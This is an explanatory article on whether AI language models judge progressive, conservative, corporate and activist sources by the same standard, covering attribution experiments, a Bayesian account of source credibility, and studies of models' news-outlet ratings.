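# Symmetric source evaluation: do AI systems judge progressive, conservative, corporate and activist sources by the same standard?

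## What it means to judge sources alike

Symmetric source evaluation means judging every source by the same standard, whatever its politics or interests. This now matters in practice for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because they select which pages to use, which to cite and which claims to pass on to the user. Researchers usually study it by showing a model the same text attributed to different sources.

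*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) reports one such comparison. GPT-6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, rated a short argument about American AI policy that appealed to national security. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average rating was 0.359 when the text was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war organisation, and 0.639 when it was attributed to College Republicans, a student group. The model gave each rating in a separate request, so it could not compare the two versions directly.

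That gap is a mistake if the rating was supposed to measure the strength of the reasoning, which is the same in both versions. It may be justified if the rating was supposed to measure how far a reader should believe claims the text makes without proof, since the source's name could reasonably affect that. The model may also have doubted that an anti-war group would write this text, and its written evaluation of the CODEPINK version did question the attribution. The study included no version without a name, so it cannot show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the rating or College Republicans' name raised it.

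### How a model meets a source

A model is trained to predict an enormous body of text that mentions newspapers, companies, ministries and pressure groups, and includes much of what they publish. Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) conjecture that the model absorbs the reputations of these organisations along with the facts about them. An older experiment, reported in *Taken out of context* (2023), makes the idea plausible. Researchers fine-tuned a model, which means they trained it further, on a small, specially prepared set of texts in which two outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of various chatbots. Other passages named no outlet but agreed with one of the two. When those passages agreed with TechNews most of the time, the model learned to repeat TechNews's answers, although nobody had told it which outlet to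 trust.

A chatbot encounters sources a second time during retrieval, when it searches for pages and chooses which to read before it answers. In *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026), the model sends a query and gets back up to ten results, each with a title, some content and a web address, which can identify the source on its own. The model then picks from the list or searches again.

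A user can also give the model a document and ask for a summary or an opinion. A letterhead or byline may name the source, or the model may have only the user's word that the text comes from a certain company or charity. The model often can't verify the source.

In all of these settings, the model needs to estimate source credibility, meaning how far a source deserves to be believed on the matter at hand. Models rarely have the evidence to work this out from scratch, and neither do people. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) points out that human researchers sort web pages by simple signs such as the publisher, the style and whether the page refers to reputable sources. A credibility heuristic is a shortcut of this kind, in which a model uses facts about a source to decide how much to trust it, often without saying so.

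Some shortcuts for judging a source are better than others. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models shifted their beliefs more for popular news sites than for less popular ones, but no more for reliable sites than for unreliable ones. Khan and colleagues found that models often responded differently to an outlet's age depending on whether the text gave the number of years or the founding date, even though both give the same information.

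A model may also judge a source's reliability correctly and then ignore that judgment. Ahdritz and Kleiman tested models that could correctly say which of several sources were better, then gave them a question whose only available answer appeared in an untrustworthy document, such as a piece of fan fiction. The instructions told the models to disregard dubious sources and admit ignorance. Every model still failed more than 35 percent of the time, and most repeated the dubious answer nearly always. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and those that reasoned at length before answering did better across the test as a whole. An audit that asks a model to rank newspapers therefore measures its stated opinion of them, which may have little to do with how it treats one that turns up in a search.

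### Three questions behind one score

Loi argues that a judge of texts should make three separate assessments: the quality of the argument's reasoning and evidence, whoever wrote it; the source's credibility on the matter in question; and the plausibility of the attribution, or whether the named source really said it.

A source's credibility has to be judged subject by subject, because hardly any source is reliable about everything. Loi gives the example of an oncologist and a nutritionist, who are not equally qualified to judge whether chemotherapy works. Models make this distinction to some extent. When Khan and colleagues asked models to choose between papers with equivalent content, the models favoured the one labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time if the subject was medicine, and 19 percent of the time if it was computer vision. This is a fairly sensible way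 to judge a source, though it would be a poor way to decide which paper argues better.

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) includes a case in which a model seems to confuse who wrote a statement with whether it is true or well argued. The researchers asked DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, how far it agreed with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence. Its agreement was 85 percent when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0 percent when it was attributed to "a person from China". The model's stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to uphold the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. That expectation might be a reason to wonder who wrote the statement, but it is no reason to think the statement false or badly argued. The researchers chose this extreme example for illustration.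 Over all 24 topics in the study, the same model's agreement was about 6 points lower with the Chinese attribution than with no attribution.

Even when the questions are kept apart, the answer to one may affect the answer to another. If an argument rests on a figure that only the source could know, doubts about the source are also doubts about the figure, and they weaken the conclusion. Loi asks the judge to state this connection. Conversely, a statement against the speaker's own interest, such as a tobacco executive's admission that smoking is harmful, may deserve extra belief because of who made it.

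### Equal treatment and equal outcome

"Judging sources alike" can mean equal treatment or equal outcome. Equal treatment means applying the same rule to every source, whatever scores result. Each score depends only on the facts the rule allows to count, such as a source's record of accuracy on a subject, so two sources that match on those facts get the same score. Equal outcome means that each group of sources ends up with the same average score, so progressive outlets, for example, average the same as conservative ones.

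A judge can apply the same standard to two sources and still give them different scores. Suppose the *Harbour Courier* leans conservative and the *Valley Voice* leans progressive. A judge checks 100 factual claims from each against the same records and scores each paper by the share that hold up. The *Courier* gets 90 right and the *Voice* 75, so they score 0.90 and 0.75. The judge has favoured neither paper, and could give both the midpoint of 0.825 only by lowering one score and raising the other because of which paper it was. Equal scores can also hide unequal treatment. If the judge overlooked fifteen of the *Voice*'s errors, both papers would score 0.90.

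Now suppose that 80 of the *Courier*'s claims were about court cases and 20 about medicine, while the *Voice*'s were the other way round. Suppose also that both papers get 95 percent of their court claims and 70 percent of their medical claims right. The totals are the same as before (76 + 14 = 90 for the *Courier*, 19 + 56 = 75 for the *Voice*), but the two papers are equally reliable on each subject. A model that favored the *Courier* over the *Voice* on a medical story because of its higher overall score would be making a mistake, even though the score is accurate. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) notes this weakness of global ratings, which give a source a single score although its credibility varies with the claim.

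The definition of equal treatment also has a gap. If *x* may include a source's politics, then "take ten points off every conservative outlet" is a single rule that applies to everyone, so *x* must exclude political side. Facts that only correlate with politics are harder to handle. A rule that rewards journalism prizes is the same for all sources, but if the juries prefer one side, the scores will reflect that preference, and people will then dispute whether prizes are evidence of accuracy. People have a similar dispute about expert ratings of news outlets and whether the raters are even-handed.

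Researchers who find a difference in scores, or in how often a model picks a source, still have to work out what caused it. Song and colleagues, who studied 12 models choosing among products, hotels and scholarly papers, note that a model may pick one site more often because its items are better or because they appear higher on the page. They therefore compared only items that met the same requirements of the user's request, and rotated the results so that every item appeared in every position. Differences between sites remained. Ten of the 12 models favoured hotels from Booking.com, and half avoided those from Expedia.

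They then compared items where one met one requirement fewer than the other, counting only the cases in which the model picked exactly one of the two. The models picked the worse item in a median of 68 percent of these cases when it came from a favoured site and the better item came from an avoided one, and in 2 percent when the sites were reversed. Items that meet the same listed requirements can still differ in unlisted ways, so the researchers also swapped the site names on identical items. The models chose the same item more often under a favoured name. Hotels and shops have essentially no politics, so the result doesn't directly show how models treat progressive or conservative sources. The comparison still has the right form, because it holds merit fixed before testing the effect of the name.

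### Bias about sources and slant in answers

Public argument about "biased AI" is mostly about the political slant of what a model says in its own voice, rather than how it judges sources. In mid-2026, for example, the *Washington Post* put political questions to six models and checked whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70 percent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 43 percent and xAI's Grok 4.3 in 40 percent. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative, did so in 50 percent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93 percent of the time.

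The test measured the models' own arguments, not how they treat sources. A model could argue for higher taxes on the wealthy in every answer and still judge a conservative institute's figures by the same standard as a progressive one's, or it could present both sides every time and silently discount all the conservative institute's figures. The test also counts outcomes, and an even split of arguments is not always accurate. The Decoder notes that right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus on some of the topics. That is a much weaker defence of an uneven split on the death penalty, which GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against, because that question depends largely on values.

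The two kinds of bias can be hard to tell apart by looking only at a model's choices. A model that recommends mostly left-leaning news articles may be responding to their politics, or it may favour certain well-known outlets that happen to lean left. Khan and colleagues found that accounting for a model's preferences among outlets substantially changed the conclusions about its political bias in choosing news.

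### What is at stake

A model's judgements of credibility influence readers. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) had 1,000 people rate political headlines, some shown with an assessment by ChatGPT and some with bias labels from GroundNews, a news-comparison service. ChatGPT's assessments influenced people of all political leanings, while conservatives gave the GroundNews labels less weight. The title overstates the results, because the GroundNews labels raised average accuracy ratings slightly more than ChatGPT's assessments did. Still, if a model unfairly rates one side's sources as less credible, readers on both sides are likely to follow it.

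A reputation for bias, deserved or not, can also make an AI system less able to correct misconceptions. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held some belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person discussed the belief with ChatGPT over three rounds. Without any warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale. Among people who had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party, it fell by 0.86 points, 28 percent less (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 40). These people also wrote more and argued back more. A general warning that AI systems can be biased, with no party mentioned, made almost no difference. The experiment covered one short conversation with one model, GPT-4.1.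 It changed only what people believed about the model, whose instructions were the same in every group.

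## Which rule is fair: ignoring the source, or weighing every source the same way

Equal treatment requires one rule for every source, but many rules would qualify. An AI system could ignore the source's name and assess only the text. It could trust each source according to its record of accuracy, even if some sources then score lower than others. It could also consider why a source would make a claim, using the same reasoning for a trade association as for a protest group. All three approaches are even-handed, but they often lead to different judgments of the same text.

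Loi divides such rules into "Platonic" and "Liberal" norms, neither of which refers to party politics, and defends the Liberal approach. Platonic norms set out correct reasoning in advance and treat ignoring the source as the neutral default. Loi takes the name from Karl Popper's criticism of political philosophies that claim privileged access to the truth. Liberal norms fix a procedure and leave the conclusion open. They let a judge use facts about the source if it does so openly and by the same logic for everyone. Trust based on track records could fit either family, since a Platonic designer might include rules about expertise and accuracy from the start.

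### Judging the text alone

The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out that a person who offers a logical argument isn't asking anyone to take her word for it. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) develop this point in *Epistemic Vigilance*, arguing that a logical proof is believable and a contradiction unbelievable regardless of how trustworthy the source is. When an argument states all its reasons, the source's name can only distract readers, and people are easily distracted. In a 2018 experiment by Hanel and colleagues, which Loi cites, Democrats and Republicans agreed more with the same uncontroversial aphorisms when the researchers credited them to politicians from their own party.

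Ignoring the source also has practical advantages. The judge doesn't have to assess anyone's motives or politics, so prejudice about them is less likely to affect the rating. An unknown blogger's text is judged the same way as a ministry's. The rule is easy to audit too. If the judge rates the same text under two different names, any difference in the ratings beyond chance is a violation.

Loi accepts this for claims the judge can inspect, such as a mathematical proof or an experiment with transparent methods. He rejects it for testimony, meaning claims the judge has to take on someone's word, and argues that most of what AI systems read is testimony. Suppose a trade body reports that 400 of its member firms would cut jobs under a new tax. The report may be clear and consistent even if nobody surveyed the firms, and reading it closely won't show whether anyone did.

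A text can also mislead without containing anything false. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a researcher, funded by a drug company, who truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not. The funding gives a reader reason to ask about the other patients, and a judge that ignores the source would miss that warning.

Ignoring the source prevents bias based on its name, but the judge's own beliefs can still bias the judgment. According to Sperber and colleagues, people test a new claim against the beliefs that come to mind as they interpret it. If a judge's background beliefs lean to one side, that side's texts will seem more plausible even with every name deleted.

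### Trusting a record

According to Sperber and colleagues, a reliable informant must be competent and benevolent, meaning that she has genuine information and intends to share it. A record of checked claims is evidence of both, and readers can use it without guessing what the source knows or intends. Sperber and colleagues also review experiments in which even three-year-olds considered past accuracy when choosing whom to believe.

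This rule gives unequal scores whenever records differ, and its defenders can argue that it should. They can draw on "Testimonial Injustice", a chapter of the philosopher Miranda Fricker's 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*. Fricker argues that a hearer's duty is to match her trust to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. She concludes that credibility, unlike wealth or health care, isn't something to share out fairly. On this view, a low score is fair to a source with a poor record, and a judge shouldn't aim for equal average scores for progressive and conservative sources.

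Fricker adds that credibility is not generally in limited supply, so people need not compete for it. That is truer of conversation than of a chatbot's search. If a chatbot reads only three of ten pages, trusting one source more than it deserves can keep the chatbot from reading another.

Checking track records may also make sources more honest. In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, Sperber (2013) argues that people speak honestly largely because their listeners are on guard against being misinformed. If models ignored sources' past errors, sources would have less reason to avoid new ones.

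But a record describes how a source usually behaves, and the claim at hand may be unusual. Sperber and colleagues imagine a woman who is generally trustworthy about Japanese prints but less so when she is selling one. New sources have no record, and an established source's record depends on which claims fact-checkers chose to examine.

### Asking why this source says this

Joan's case requires what Sperber and colleagues call epistemic vigilance, the mental mechanisms that protect people from being misinformed by others. Vigilance can concern the content of a message or its source. Sperber and colleagues stress that it supports trust, just as people can walk comfortably through a crowd of strangers because everyone watches where the others are going.

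People adjust their trust to a speaker's motives. In an experiment in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, participants became more vigilant when their informants stood to benefit, as the researchers' mathematical model had predicted. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of vigilance in AI agents, cites earlier research in which people found scientific work less credible after learning it was privately funded.

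Loi bases his proposal on this idea and on Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that human reasoning evolved mainly to persuade other people and evaluate their arguments. He compares a conservative policy institute that argues for a carbon tax with a source that everyone expects to argue for one. Their arguments may be identical, but the institute might lose donors and allies by making its case, so it is unlikely to do so without a good reason. Its statement against interest is a costly signal, a message that carries information because the sender stands to lose something by sending it.

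Loi attaches three conditions to this extra credit. The source must really have made the statement. Departing from its expected position must have real disadvantages for the source, and these must bear on its reliability. The judge must also know enough about the context to assess those disadvantages. Loi says the judge should "let context determine inputs but not structure", so the reasoning is the same for progressive, conservative, corporate and activist sources, and only the facts about each source differ.

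This is one of eight principles in what Loi calls an epistemic constitution, a set of explicit rules for how AI systems form and express beliefs. Besides crediting costly signals, a system should:

- make its reasons available for examination
- answer challenges with reasons
- revise its policies when it has grounds to, and not merely because someone pushes
- express as much confidence as the evidence supports
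- show where its claims come from
- represent disagreements fairly
- keep its judgements stable when only the framing changes.

His test for each principle comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A policy for forming beliefs passes if nobody who wants a cooperative, self-correcting inquiry could reasonably reject it. Hiding one's reasons fails, for example, because anyone who needed to correct a mistake could object to it.

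Many texts mix claims that can be checked directly with claims that rest on the source's word, and Loi wants the judge to treat the two differently. The judge would check the logic and arithmetic without regard to the source, use facts about the source to assess premises that rest on its word, and say which parts got which treatment. Loi also wants the judge to consider who is in a position to know. A factory owner and a neighbour downstream have access to different facts about a chemical spill, regardless of which of them is more honest.

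### The common structure, in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows what "the same structure with different inputs" means. Write P(true) for the probability that a claim is true before the source speaks, and P(true | said) for the probability once the source has asserted it. The rule gives:

P(true | said) = P(said | true) × P(true) / P(said)

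P(false | said) = P(said | false) × P(false) / P(said)

Dividing one line by the other removes P(said) and leaves:

**posterior odds = prior odds × P(said | true) / P(said | false)**

Odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so odds of 1 mean 50 percent. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability that the source would make the claim if it were true divided by the probability that the source would make it if it were false. If the ratio is 1, the source's statement leaves the judge's odds unchanged.

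A track record can supply the ratio in simple cases. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* describes a less than fully reliable source as one that is better than a randomiser but worse than a truth-teller. If a source answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90 percent of the time whichever answer is correct, its "yes" has a ratio of 0.90/0.10, or 9. A source that says yes to everything will also be right 90 percent of the time if the correct answer is yes in nine cases out of ten, but its "yes" has a ratio of 1. A high accuracy score alone therefore doesn't tell the judge how much a particular statement is worth.

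In an invented example, a text contains the claim that a proposed carbon tax would cut a country's emissions by a tenth within five years. The text might come from the Meadow Trust, an environmental charity that would back the tax anyway, or from the Foundry Council, which represents heavy industry and normally opposes such taxes. The judge estimates that the Trust would make this claim with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.90 if it were false. For the Council, the estimates are 0.30 and 0.05.

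| Source of the claim | P(said given true) | P(said given false) | Ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow Trust | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Foundry Council | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 86% |
| Foundry Council, with a 20% chance that the attribution is false | 0.34 | 0.14 | 2.4 | 71% |

The Trust's ratio is low because it was very likely to endorse the claim whether or not it was true, which doesn't mean that it lies. Its silence would be stronger evidence. If it declined to make the claim, the ratio would be 0.05/0.10, and the odds would halve. The Council's statement isn't strong evidence just because it is surprising. If the Council made unpredictable statements and would assert this one with probability 0.30 whether true or false, its ratio would be 1.

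The same logic applies when the roles are reversed. If the claim were that the tax would close several steelworks, the Council would be likely to make it whether or not it was true, so an admission from the Trust should get the larger ratio. A judge that gave a ratio of 6 to industry's admissions and 2 to environmentalists' would need to justify the gap by some difference in the facts.

The bottom row of the table allows for the possibility that the Council never wrote the text. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensics, gives the general method, which is to add up the ways in which a report could arise, from real evidence or from fabricated evidence. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the attribution is false, and that a false attribution would produce this text with probability 0.5 whether or not the claim is true. Then:

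P(said | true) = 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.34

P(said | false) = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14

Here "said" means that a text with the Council's name on it makes the claim. The Council's ratio falls from 6 to about 2.4. The Trust's barely changes, from 1.06 to 1.05, because it was already close to 1.

Reading the text should also change the judge's view of the attribution. If the claim started at even odds, the chance that the text is falsely attributed rises from 20 percent to about 42 percent when it bears the Council's name, and falls to about 12 percent when it bears the Trust's. So a judge that becomes suspicious when an industry group praises a carbon tax is reasoning correctly. But this suspicion only moves the ratio towards 1, so the judge should give the claim less extra credit, not treat it as less likely than before. With a 20 percent risk, the ratio couldn't fall below 1 even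 if forgers produced this text every time the claim was false and never when it was true. A penalty would be justified only if the risk of forgery were higher and there were evidence that forgers favour false claims.

### Why argument quality stays the same

None of these numbers changes the quality of the argument. The reasons are the same under both letterheads, so a judge that scores the reasoning at 0.6 for the Meadow Trust should also score it at 0.6 for the Foundry Council, even though it believes the conclusion more when it comes from the Council. Any extra trust or doubt about the Council's private data should affect only the judgement of the source.

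Suppose the text also contains a calculation, and checking it would triple the odds that the claim is true, whichever group's name is on the text. Combined with the ratios above, the text then multiplies the odds by about 3.2 if it comes from the Trust and by 18 if it comes from the Council. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the group's endorsement reflects something beyond the calculation, such as knowledge of its members' factories. If the group endorsed the claim only because of the calculation, a judge that has already checked it learns nothing more from the endorsement, and the source's ratio becomes 1. The same formula therefore implies that a judge who has checked a proof should ignore its source, because the judge has already inspected everything the source relied on.

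Psychologists use models that treat source reliability and argument strength as separate inputs. Karabelnicoff and Madsen, in *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?* (2025), tested one on 232 people who read workplace emails containing advice. The sender was either reliable or unreliable, and the argument relied on either data or personal opinion. Participants estimated how likely the recipient was to follow the advice, before and after reading it. On a scale from 0 to 100, the change in their estimates was about 21 points higher when the sender was reliable and about 19 points higher when the argument was strong. Both inputs affected persuasion, but a rating of the argument alone should still reflect only the argument.

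### How prejudice can enter through the inputs

A judge can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still be unfair, because the rule can be applied to any probabilities. If a judge believes that industry groups will say anything, it will give the Foundry Council the same 0.30 chance of making a claim whether the claim is true or false, and so learn nothing from what the Council says. This is the most serious objection to the approach. A less obvious version of it concerns how judges learn whom to trust.

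In a model by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, a source is either fully reliable or answers at random. Two judges using this model might both give a source a 60 percent chance of being reliable, and agree that a random source would assert a given claim half the time. If the source then asserts a politically contested claim, a judge who already thought the claim 80 percent likely would raise the source's chance of being reliable to 71 percent, while one who thought the claim 20 percent likely would lower it to about 38 percent. After many such statements, a judge with one-sided opinions would distrust the other side's sources while applying the same rule to every source.

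People seem to learn in a similar way. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found support for this model in an experiment on how people revise their trust in a source. A judge can avoid the worst of the problem by revising estimates of a source's reliability only on independently checked claims, for instance those checked against court records or published statistics. How well a claim fits the judge's own opinions should count for little. Track records therefore still matter, as a safeguard on the judge's estimates of what a source would say and when.

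Fricker explains why a bad input can be unfair as well as inaccurate. She accepts that hearers need stereotypes, or generalisations about kinds of people, to judge credibility quickly. Some are reliable, such as the expectation that a family doctor knows about common illnesses. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the evidence supports, which wrongs the speaker as someone capable of knowing things. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice*, she defines a stereotype as prejudicial when it resists counter-evidence because of ethically bad feelings about the group. The article gives the example of Solomon, a boy raised in a small community to believe that women are worse at abstract thought. While he sees no evidence against the belief, he is mistaken but not irrational. If he kept the belief after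 studying beside very capable women at university, it would be a prejudice.

Fricker's main example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a Black man falsely accused of rape in 1930s Alabama, ran from his accuser's house, and the prosecutor treats this as a sign of guilt. If he had stayed, people would have blamed him for that too. In Bayesian terms, a jury like this one gives his testimony a likelihood ratio close to 1 whatever he says, so even true testimony barely changes its belief in his guilt.

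Fricker does not count an honest mistake about a source as an injustice. She imagines a philosopher who gives too little weight to a colleague's views on ethics after finding him listed online under medical sciences, when he is in fact a medical ethicist. The philosopher has misjudged his credibility but done him no injustice, because no prejudice was involved. This distinction offers limited comfort to people who rely on a model, because a model can repeat an innocent error in millions of conversations and do a source more harm than one person's prejudice.

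Loi, citing Fricker, answers the objection with a safeguard. A model should base a source's expected position on its institutional commitments, track record and public statements, not on stereotypes, and should show that basis so that others can contest it. For the Foundry Council, the basis might be its past submissions to parliament. The safeguard would rule out attributing the Chinese government's view on Taiwan to "a person from China", as DeepSeek's model did, because a person's nationality isn't a record of what they have said.

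Disclosure makes bad inputs easier to find, but it can't guarantee that the stated inputs produced the score. Loi himself warns against assuming that a model's written evaluation reflects the computation behind its rating. A model's stated reasons need checking against its behaviour, for example by having it rate two groups with matching records and opposite politics.

### When the costs of dissent are hard to measure

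Loi notes that a progressive source arguing a conservative position may face different social consequences from a conservative source arguing a progressive one. These might be lost funding, lost standing among colleagues, or the discomfort of contradicting oneself. He therefore objects to fixed rules such as "give every unexpected statement the same bonus", which would treat a risky departure from a source's usual position the same as a safe one.

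The point is sound, but it is also a problem for his own proposal, because someone still has to estimate the costs. In the carbon tax example, the result depends almost entirely on the probability that the Foundry Council would endorse a false claim. The ratio is 15 if that probability is 0.02, 6 if it is 0.05, and 3 if it is 0.10. A judge could not distinguish these figures with much confidence from any available record, because groups rarely depart from their positions and so there are few cases to learn from. A model that used 0.02 for one political camp and 0.10 for the other would give the first camp's dissenters five times as much weight, though each figure would look reasonable by itself.

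Audiences can also trust speakers less for dissenting. *Testimonial injustice and prescriptive credibility deficits* (2020) extends Fricker's account to people who lose credibility because they defy a stereotype about how they ought to behave. A judge that copied this reaction would penalise statements that may deserve extra credibility, because speaking out despite the backlash can give an outside observer reason to take the speaker more seriously.

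Loi replies that a judge should state its uncertainty when it can't establish the costs, instead of applying the bonus mechanically. In practice this means reporting a range of ratios and staying near 1 when there is little context. The advice is sensible, but a model often has only a name and a paragraph to go on, so following it takes away some of the method's advantage over ignoring the source.

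Loi's broader case against Platonic norms is that nobody can specify correct reasoning about sources in advance. Bayes' rule suggests the narrower conclusion that designers can specify the structure and some of the safeguards in advance, but the numbers have to come from each case. Loi accepts that two systems following identical norms may weigh downsides differently and reach different judgements. This flexibility makes it harder to check for bias, because a model's defenders can attribute almost any difference in how it treats two sources to context. Loi leaves turning his principles into auditable standards to future work.

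### Concessions made for show

Sources can also exploit the rule. The psychologist Robert Cialdini, whom Loi cites, advises persuaders to acknowledge a weakness before presenting their strengths, because audiences may take the admission as a sign of honesty. An organisation can do the same on a larger scale. Suppose the Foundry Council expects the government to choose between a carbon tax and strict limits on each factory, and fears the limits more. It might praise the tax whether or not the tax would work. If the probability of praise were 0.30 when the tax would work and 0.25 when it wouldn't, the ratio would be only 1.2, but someone who hadn't heard about the limits would find the statement just as surprising.

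Bayes' rule can account for staged concessions, since a motive to stage one raises P(said | false) and so lowers the likelihood ratio. Loi adds that a persuasive purpose doesn't automatically cancel the evidence. A statement can really hurt a group even when the group hopes to gain from it, so the judge has to ask whether that harm is a reason to believe the statement.

A source's claim that it made a sacrifice for its position is poor evidence that it did. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), which studies how AI agents respond to pressure from users, points out that making such a claim requires no sacrifice, so a listener learns little from it if the speaker's goals may differ from the listener's. Anyone can begin a message with "as a lifelong opponent of carbon taxes". Resignations, lost donors and votes against a party's leadership are harder to fake, and other people can confirm them.

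The harder problem is that sources adapt. If campaign groups and companies learned that chatbots give extra weight to concessions, they would make more of them, and the concessions would become less informative. A judge that kept using a ratio of 6 would then reward a tactic, so it would have to revise the ratio by checking how often earlier concessions proved true and whether they harmed the groups that made them.

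## What happens when models are asked to score news outlets

The most direct way to learn how a model judges sources is to ask it for an outlet rating, a single reliability score for a whole publication. Researchers can then compare its scores with those from rating organisations and panels of ordinary people. In studies of American news, most models favoured left-leaning outlets more than human experts did. Whether that makes the models unfair depends partly on whether the experts are fair, and American officials have accused one of the main rating organisations of favouring the left too.

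### Nine models and 7,523 websites

*Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) is the largest of these studies. Its latest version tests nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1. All nine date from 2024 and are now old.

Yang and Menczer told each model that it was "an assistant to determine the credibility of websites". They then gave it a web address, such as reuters.com, and asked for a rating from 0 (very low credibility) to 1 (very high), with a short explanation. A model with no information about the site was supposed to answer −1. The prompt included no articles, so the models could rely only on their training. For comparison, Yang and Menczer used expert ratings that Lin, Lasser and colleagues had combined from six sources in 2023. After removing inactive sites, they had 7,523 left.

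Every model rated Reuters 0.9 or higher, but the models had trouble with obscure sites. Among models from the same company, larger ones more often answered −1, meaning they didn't know the site, and smaller ones made more mistakes. Only 3,077 of the sites, or 41 percent, got a rating from all nine models. Five models mistook aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. Another, OpenAI's o1-mini, attributed it to an "American Lebanese Democratic Federation" and rated it 0.7. The other three did better by answering that they didn't know the site.

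The models agreed with one another much more (average Spearman correlation 0.79) than with the experts (0.50). This correlation is 1 when two raters put the outlets in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarise descriptions of each outlet from their training data, much of which they probably share. If so, nine matching ratings are closer to one judgement than to nine independent ones. Larger models weren't consistently more accurate, and the older GPT-3.5's correlation with the experts was also 0.50.

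To look for political bias, the researchers classified 2,683 of the outlets as left- or right-leaning by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared them more on Twitter. They then subtracted the expert rating from the model's rating. The experts rated the left-leaning outlets higher on average, and a model that merely agreed with them would show no bias by this measure. Seven of the nine models still favoured the left to a statistically significant degree. GPT-4 and o1-mini did not, although the paper's abstract attributes a liberal bias to all nine.

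The researchers also added a line to the prompt telling the model that it identified as a Democrat, an Independent or a Republican. All nine models favoured right-leaning outlets as Republicans, and all but o1-mini favoured left-leaning ones as Democrats. As Independents, five showed no significant bias and four still leaned left, though less than they did as Democrats. Every model's ratings were also closer to the experts' in the Independent role than in its default setting. Because only the assigned role changed between these ratings, the shift can be interpreted without comparing them to expert ratings. A chatbot that adapts to a user's politics could plausibly change how it rates newspapers in the same way.

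The evidence about the default setting is less clear because the paper reports the political gaps as t-statistics, which measure how clearly a difference stands out from noise, not how large it is. With thousands of outlets, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

Subtracting the expert rating can also create a false political gap if a model uses more of the scale than the experts do. Suppose the experts give one group of outlets 0.8 and another 0.4, and a model stretches these to 0.9 and 0.3 without regard to politics. The difference is then +0.1 for the higher-rated group and -0.1 for the lower-rated group. If the higher-rated group leans left, the result looks like liberal bias. Comparing left- and right-leaning outlets with the same expert rating would avoid most of this problem.

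### What the models go by

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, came closer to that comparison. They gave six models the text of 2,286 English-language homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable. They compared the answers with the ratings of NewsGuard, an American company that assesses news sites. NewsGuard considered 1,188 of the outlets reliable and 1,098 unreliable. Five of the models date from 2024 and the newest, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, came out in April 2025, so these results are old too.

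The models recognised between 85 and 97 percent of the unreliable outlets, but GPT-4o mini also rejected 32 percent of the reliable ones and Llama 4 Maverick rejected 35 percent. The researchers repeatedly drew 40 outlets from each combination of political leaning and NewsGuard verdict, so that every group counted equally. In these samples, all six models called reliable right-leaning outlets unreliable more often than they did reliable centrist or left-leaning ones.

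Loru and colleagues don't think this shows a partisan preference. They suggest that extremist rhetoric and misinformation often appear together in training data, so a model may mistake legitimate conservative journalism for a conspiracy site because the two share some vocabulary. Even if that is the cause, a model that marks down a reliable conservative paper for sharing vocabulary with unreliable sites still isn't treating it the same as a reliable liberal one.

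The models also listed keywords to explain their verdicts, though these lists are only the models' own accounts of their reasons. They often picked "trump", "biden" and "deep state" from the homepages of unreliable outlets, and right-leaning terms appeared almost exclusively in descriptions of those outlets. Some models treated "local news" as a sign of reliability.

In a further test, the researchers removed the homepage and gave the models only the web address. Performance fell only a little, as measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini from 0.79 to 0.77. Both models could have done most of the task by remembering an outlet's reputation, so an outlet that had improved, or had always been better than its reputation, might gain little from having the model read its pages.

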